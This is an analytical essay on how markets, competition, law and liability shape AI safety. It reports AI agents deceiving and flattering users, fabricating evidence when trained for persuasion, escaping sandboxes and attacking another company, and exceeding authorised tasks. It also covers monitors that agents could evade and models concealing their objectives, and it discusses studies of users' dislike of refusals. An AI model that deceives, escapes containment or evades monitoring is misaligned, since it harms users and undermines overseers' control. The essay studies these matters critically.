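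El and Zou also asked real people to choose between Llama's pitches, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasion seems real. But deception can't explain most of it. Llama's win rate was 5.9 percentage points higher after text feedback, and GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of its pitches as misleading. Even if every flagged pitch won only because of a false claim, more than half of the gain would come from pitches with nothing flagged, so a seller could discard the misleading pitches and keep most of the extra sales.

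The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, income and education, the trained models won at least as often as before. Populism and misrepresentation still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The experiment leaves out most of the penalties a dishonest seller would face. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product listing didn't mention the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it, write a bad review and shop elsewhere next time. The simulated buyers never received the product or came back, so the chance of detection, as the theory of hidden quality defines it, was zero.

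The training didn't require a competitor either, since both versions came from the same model. A monopolist that tests its advertisements would do much the same. The study is therefore better evidence about training on customers' approval than about competition between firms.

### Later experiments on persuasion and trade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues found that stronger training produced much more deception. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who reported the probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

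Before training, the AI prosecutor made up about one piece of evidence per trial. After 100 rounds of training against a stubborn juror, it made up more than six. It also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues had it sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks it had not trained on.

Lying seems to have worked better here than in El and Zou's sales task. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with success, though logical argument also helped. But the juror was extremely easy to persuade. The chance of conviction rose from 10% to about 96% on average, so the trained prosecutor could get almost anyone convicted. Human customers may be harder to fool, especially when they can check a claim.

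Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable tactics, honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the model to spot fabrications did not work reliably by itself. Ordinary persuasion training also made models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so an operator can't count on an agent to report its fabrications.

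Agents can mislead one another without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between competing business agents and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when they were short of stock or had just received a misaligned email themselves. The rate declined over time, and more capable models were no more honest than weaker ones.

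*MemeEconomy* (2026) found that ethical agents earned more in a simulated market where ten models chose content to trade. Telling the models that their survival depended on their earnings still raised the share of harmful choices by 14.8 percentage points on average. The models had misjudged what would sell, so a real operator watching its sales would have had a reason to correct them. It is unclear how far this applies outside the simulation, because its designers decided what the market would reward.

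### Flattery

The best evidence on consumers concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

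Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who received flattery were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chats they were 13% more willing to use the model again.

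This would give an operator a clear commercial reason to flatter customers, if what they intend after one conversation predicts what they do over months. It may not, because someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend as a result could come to distrust the adviser.

The comparison also exaggerates how much users prefer flattery to ordinary frankness. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the critical model in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of those users had probably behaved well, so they had good reason to rate the model lower. A balanced model might have done much better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral answers as approval.

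### Refusals

Users dislike refusals even more consistently. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. Models that refused on ethical grounds won much less often than models that answered, and less often than models that declined because they lacked the ability. The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive or the refusal gave a detailed explanation. Developers advertise their positions in the Arena's rankings, so a developer whose model refuses requests can lose publicity as well as users.

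*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones and least satisfied when the model said it couldn't answer. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction remained slightly lower than with a model that never refused. Refusals also didn't significantly change how participants felt about the model's other answers, so the experiment found no sign that customers would trust an agent more after it admitted ignorance.

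A developer can reduce the penalty by changing how its model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intentions explained almost none. Participants reacted far better to a model that gave general information and left out the dangerous details than to a flat refusal. That approach takes some work, but the developer doesn't have to choose between safety and popularity.

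The people in these studies mostly wanted answers for themselves. A company that buys an agent to talk to its customers may mind a refusal less if the alternative is a wrong answer that it has to honour.

### How ratings turn tastes into selection

A slight preference among users can decide which version of a model survives. Suppose a company tests a flattering version against a frank one, and 52% of users prefer the flattering one. If 100 users vote, the flattering version wins about two tests in three. With 1,000 votes it wins nine in ten, and with 10,000 it wins almost every time.

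Few of those users would change supplier over such a small difference, but the company still releases the flattering version and uses it as the starting point for the next test. It may repeat this process several times a year, and its models can drift towards flattery without anyone at the company wanting them to. A company with more users can detect smaller preferences, so its models may drift more reliably than a small rival's. The drift is weaker when versions differ in more important ways, because a frank version that makes fewer mistakes can still win the test.

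OpenAI made roughly this error in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that praised users extravagantly and sometimes encouraged dangerous ideas. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

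Users responded well to the flattery in the trial, but many criticized it publicly by posting absurd examples. The embarrassment reached OpenAI much faster than a gradual loss of customers would have. The public criticism worked because the flattery was obvious, and users might not have noticed a milder version.

Some users also became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They may have missed its warmth more than its flattery, but a company that looks only at ratings can't easily tell the two apart.

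One remedy is to set a limit on flattery before looking at the ratings and let users choose only among versions that pass. Using an AI model as the judge can also change the result. In a separate study, Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. It was worth $1 billion in 2023, and several families later sued it, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its accounts suggest that it would have been in serious trouble even if its product had been safe, so the bankruptcy may not show that the market punishes dangerous products.

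Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media reported from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

Character.ai tried to save money by using cheaper chips, cutting staff and building on open-weight models, and it added advertising. Computing and staff pay still averaged about $9.5 million a month from January to August 2026. Even if revenue had matched its best month ever throughout, the company would have lost over $4 million a month before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called legal costs a contributing factor but considered the business unsustainable even without them.

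The actual loss was $8 million to $9 million a month by August. Together with peak revenue, this implies that all other costs, including legal ones, were less than $5 million a month. Legal bills may have made the loss much worse, but there would have been a loss without them.

The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI more by frightening investors. Koebler points out that other AI companies with large losses have kept raising money, and Character.AI had no parent company with advertising profits to support it. An investor deciding whether to cover its losses would have had to consider possible damages and new rules on children's use. Its weak revenue was also a good reason to refuse, and the public figures can't show whether that or the legal risks mattered more.

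They also don't show that users left because of the deaths. The company told the court that it had "a large and engaged user base". The pressure that can be traced to the deaths came from courts and regulators, which can act for people harmed by a product even when most of its customers are happy. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval.

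### What business customers pay for

A business that uses an agent to serve its customers can be liable for what the agent tells them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but the ruling gives companies a reason to prefer an agent that says when it is unsure.

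It is harder to show that businesses pay more for models they trust. They pay far more for closed models than for open-weight ones with similar test scores, and Nagle and Yue listed trust in the supplier as one possible reason. But closed models may also be better in ways that the tests don't measure. A clean experiment would offer buyers the same model at two prices, with independent safety checks only at the higher price. Fin sells monitoring tools as an extra, which suggests that some clients will pay for checks that protect their own business, but not necessarily that they would pay to protect strangers.

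Operators with popular products seem to lose few customers when they fail. In April 2025, Cursor's AI customer-support agent invented a rule that a subscription worked on only one device. Angry users announced they were cancelling, and the company apologised. Yet Cursor's annualised revenue grew about 14-fold over roughly the following year. The mistake was easy to correct and Cursor corrected it quickly, so this case can't show how customers would react to repeated or expensive failures.

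Businesses also have to consider what their own customers will accept. After a court ruled against Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that defence contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might stop using them even if it thought Claude was the safest model available.

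### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the rest of the timeline from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

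Anthropic risked more than the contract because the Pentagon, unlike an ordinary customer, could also restrict what its contractors used. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's refusal. It said this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful use.

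Some consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and people online urged others to cancel ChatGPT. But download rankings measure short-term interest, and many people who try a free app never pay for it.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Earning $200 million took the company about two weeks when it signed the contract and little more than a day a year later. Losing the contract to keep the two limits therefore cost Anthropic little relative to its revenue, but nobody has published how much other business it lost because contractors avoided it.

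The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (also reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

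The case shows that an AI company can refuse a powerful customer and still grow very quickly, but not that the refusal helped. Businesses were adopting coding agents rapidly in the same months, and Anthropic sold one of the most popular. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, its revenue might have grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly because staff and customers left in protest.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract because it had many other customers. A small operator that sold mainly to the military would not have survived doing the same. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI from companies that accepted its terms.

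## What developers and operators do when safety is costly

A developer that slows down for safety can lose contracts, and a rival may build the next model first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled an extreme version of this race and found that teams would often trade safety for speed. AI companies have loosened some of their written promises because of the same competitive pressure. But in 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release.

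### The race model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, the winner depends mainly on capability, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

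A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and that win is now riskier by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

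s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins and needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e). The two values are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so at e = 1 a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

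The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk here, but the paper's abstract states the result on information too broadly. When μ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

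The model assumes a single race with one prize, but developers release AI models every few weeks, and their customers can leave after a failure. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which isn't true of checks that prevent wasted work. The model therefore describes a race between developers for a decisive lead much better than it describes competition between operators to handle a retailer's complaints. The information that increases danger in the model is about capability. Armstrong and colleagues don't model inspections of rivals' safety, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

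### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

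Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reasoning is close to the logic of the race model. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected pressure from careless rivals, before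 that pressure had forced it to choose.

The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, have strong protections and that its own are worse.

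Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The first promise resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model, where the leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead.

In the same revision, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and seeking outside reviews of these reports, which makes a lapse easier to detect. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but calls them "not hard commitments". It promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, at least as strong as they already were. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

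OpenAI had made its own rules depend on rivals ten months before Anthropic did. When it updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the protections a dangerous model needs, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

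Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The conditions are stricter than a summary of the clause suggests, and under the second, OpenAI would breach its own policy if it loosened its safeguards without saying so publicly. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company's leadership reject the advice of its internal safety group. If the last condition means that OpenAI's safeguards must be more protective than the careless rival's, the minimum falls whenever that rival lowers its standards.

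### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI added requirements in the late summer of 2026, when the pressure to keep going was strongest. In July, agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

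OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the statement on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that stronger isolation for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

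OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Like Anthropic's newer classifiers, the system uses cheap detectors to pick out suspicious cases for more expensive detectors to examine. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On 20 September another agent got onto the internet during training. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. Monitoring worked better than containment. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again suspends training of frontier models").

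OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools (quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as the end of the pause. Qianlong adds that OpenAI won't restart the affected run, so it lost whatever it had spent on it. ChatGPT and paid access to models continued as normal, so the pause delayed future models without interrupting current sales.

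Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to costing OpenAI sales. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after it had planned to release a new flagship.

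OpenAI had commercial reasons for some of this caution. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions, and an agent that attacks another company exposes its developer to lawsuits. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. A pause in training costs less if the chips can serve customers instead, though OpenAI hasn't said it used them that way.

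Anthropic made smaller changes that summer. According to a second-hand account by Qianlong, the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three in which Claude models had escaped because of misconfigured networks. The same account says the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

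Axios also stresses that neither company is stopping. Both prefer the term "pacing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but that maintaining confidence in American AI companies was worth it (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). The pauses show that a leading developer will pause for weeks, but nobody has yet seen one pause for a year or stay paused while a rival overtook it.

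### Outside evaluators and departing staff

In September, Amodei asked developers to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies followed through. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and request publication delays.

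An earlier inspection shows why this access is worth having. In August OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had been "especially focused" on certain work, including its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. METR reported in October that the agent-monitoring system it had examined over three weeks didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, and that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI was watching those runs with another system, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would not have known about the gap.

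Departing staff are another source of information about what companies do in private. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported.

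In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic had told Axios the month before that its commitment to safety hadn't changed. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

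People who resign in protest have seen things that outsiders haven't, though they aren't representative of a company's staff. Their departures can also give a company reason to be more careful, because it competes for a small number of skilled researchers and has to consider what they will tolerate. Siddiqui lists resignations and former researchers' warnings, along with the sandbox breaches, as reasons for OpenAI's more cautious tone in September.

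### What operators disclose

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined public information on 30 prominent agents. The makers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

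OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make all four, so none comes from an operator that rents its model. One would expect this if testing is a fixed cost that large companies can spread over more customers. Big developers also face more scrutiny and already publish reports on their models. An operator that discloses nothing may still test its agent and share the results privately with business clients. But clients comparing products can't favor an operator for tests they don't know about.

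### What share of spending goes on safety

No comparable figures exist for how much of their spending operators or developers devote to safety. The best recent figure is OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored 30% of its computing, for instance, the monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The estimate excludes staff, isolation, delays and alignment research.

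Anthropic's figure of about 1% isn't comparable, because its classifiers screen only for help with weapons, while OpenAI's system checks for many kinds of misconduct. In the worked example of an agent's task, a 20% overhead would add 32 cents to $1.60 of computing, leaving 8 cents of the operator's 40-cent margin. Few operators could afford that unless their rivals also took on the cost.

Promises about spending are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. In 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the work who said the team had never received that computing power.

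### Anthropic's governance and prospectus

A company can try to protect its safety spending from its investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains who will control the company after the sale.

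Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor who wanted to cut safety spending would therefore find it hard to replace the directors.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic can still lose customers to a cheaper rival, and it can still change its commitments. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the trust, and the company used that procedure to remove its promise to pause. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware law gives that right only to stockholders with a large enough holding.

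Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Anthropic writes that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

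Such warnings mainly protect the company, since investors can't easily sue over a danger they read about before buying. They don't oblige Anthropic to spend anything, but they make it harder for a future shareholder to argue that safety spending came as a surprise.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. Altman seemed to want something similar when he called on the industry, in an interview with Oreskovic, to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

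American antitrust law makes such a pact risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are very harsh on private agreements to limit output. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous.

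OpenAI can legally pause on its own, and Anthropic can legally pause after learning that OpenAI has done so. The legal risk arises if they agree to pause. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed, because similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Altman's public promise to match Anthropic is at least awkward for the defence, although he promised access for evaluators, not lower output. The subscribers also have to show that they were harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices four days after the complaint, which makes it hard to claim that the agreement raised prices, but the subscribers could argue that it delayed better models. Even a weak case can discourage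 companies from talking to each other, since a successful plaintiff collects three times the damages.

Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The EU can't grant individual waivers because, as Constantin notes, it abolished them in 2004. He adds that its only safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

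A legal requirement avoids this problem because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Anthropic's policy says that outside governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared standards. Both companies would gain if rules raised smaller rivals' fixed costs, but they may still be right that rules are needed.

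### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

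New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

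These fines are tiny for the companies that face them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

California's law also leaves most of the standard to the developer, so a company that promises more in its framework has more promises it can break. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, now keep separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI similarly has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. Separate documents let a company promise more than the law requires, but they probably also shield it from fines for breaking its most ambitious promises.

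Most agent operators, however large their revenue, fall outside these laws because they don't train frontier models, and so do companies that only host open-weight models. Developers that train efficiently can also stay below the compute threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of California's threshold. An operator could build a capable agent on such a model without the operator, host or developer having to publish a framework.

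### Liability and insurance

Under ordinary liability law, an operator can owe damages for harm its agent causes, however many customers it has. This gives the operator a reason to prevent harm that its customers wouldn't notice, but only if the victim can trace the harm to the agent and the operator can pay.

Insurance could help with payment and also give operators a reason to run checks. Suppose an operator that completes a million tasks a year pays $300,000 for cover if it runs no safety checks and $150,000 if it does. The discount comes to 15 cents per task, most of the 18 cents that checks cost in the worked example. An insurer can also demand test results that an ordinary client would not ask for.

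To set such a discount, an insurer needs data on how often agents fail, but agents change every few months. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Insurance against the largest risks may not be available at any price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

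## Whether competition selects the values of AI systems

Some writers argue that natural selection will act on companies and their software, so that the AI systems common in ten years will be those that have lost every value that made them less competitive, whatever their makers intended. A company can choose to keep a costly safety measure, but it can't control which systems become common.

Selection of values through competition requires few conditions to begin, but it is slow compared with retraining. At present, one decision by a large developer can change the values of more agents than years of competition among them can.

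### The case that costly values disappear

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two bad futures for copied minds like Hanson's uploads. In the first, minds save money by outsourcing their arithmetic, their speech and finally their decisions to specialised modules. Minds that do this are more efficient and outcompete those that don't. The result could be a rich, clever society with nobody conscious in it. In the second, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, friendship and games, because these take time from work.

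Bostrom aims to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution leads somewhere good, not to predict either future. Bostrom also points out that a type of agent can lose without dying out. Honest agents could grow in number every year and still fall to 1% of the market, leaving the other 99% of the resources to agents that do nothing we value.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, finds the same pattern in ordinary life. Once one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something everybody values, the others have to do the same or be outcompeted. When they all have, nobody has an advantage and everybody has lost what they sacrificed. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's summary of the essay, lists the two-income household among the examples. If both partners in most couples work so that they can afford a house near a good school, they bid up the price of those houses, and a couple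 with one income can no longer buy one.

Alexander also says that factors such as spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the process back, but he expects technology to weaken them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. A little generosity does achieve a lot when millions of people share the cost, for example through taxes. It achieves less when an operator has a three-cent margin, because slightly less generous rivals can undercut that operator.

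*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI. Natural selection needs variation between individuals, some resemblance between successive generations, and traits that affect how fast individuals spread. AI agents already differ in goals and abilities. Developers build new models from successful old ones and imitate their rivals' best products, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also notes. Customers adopt some agents much faster than others.

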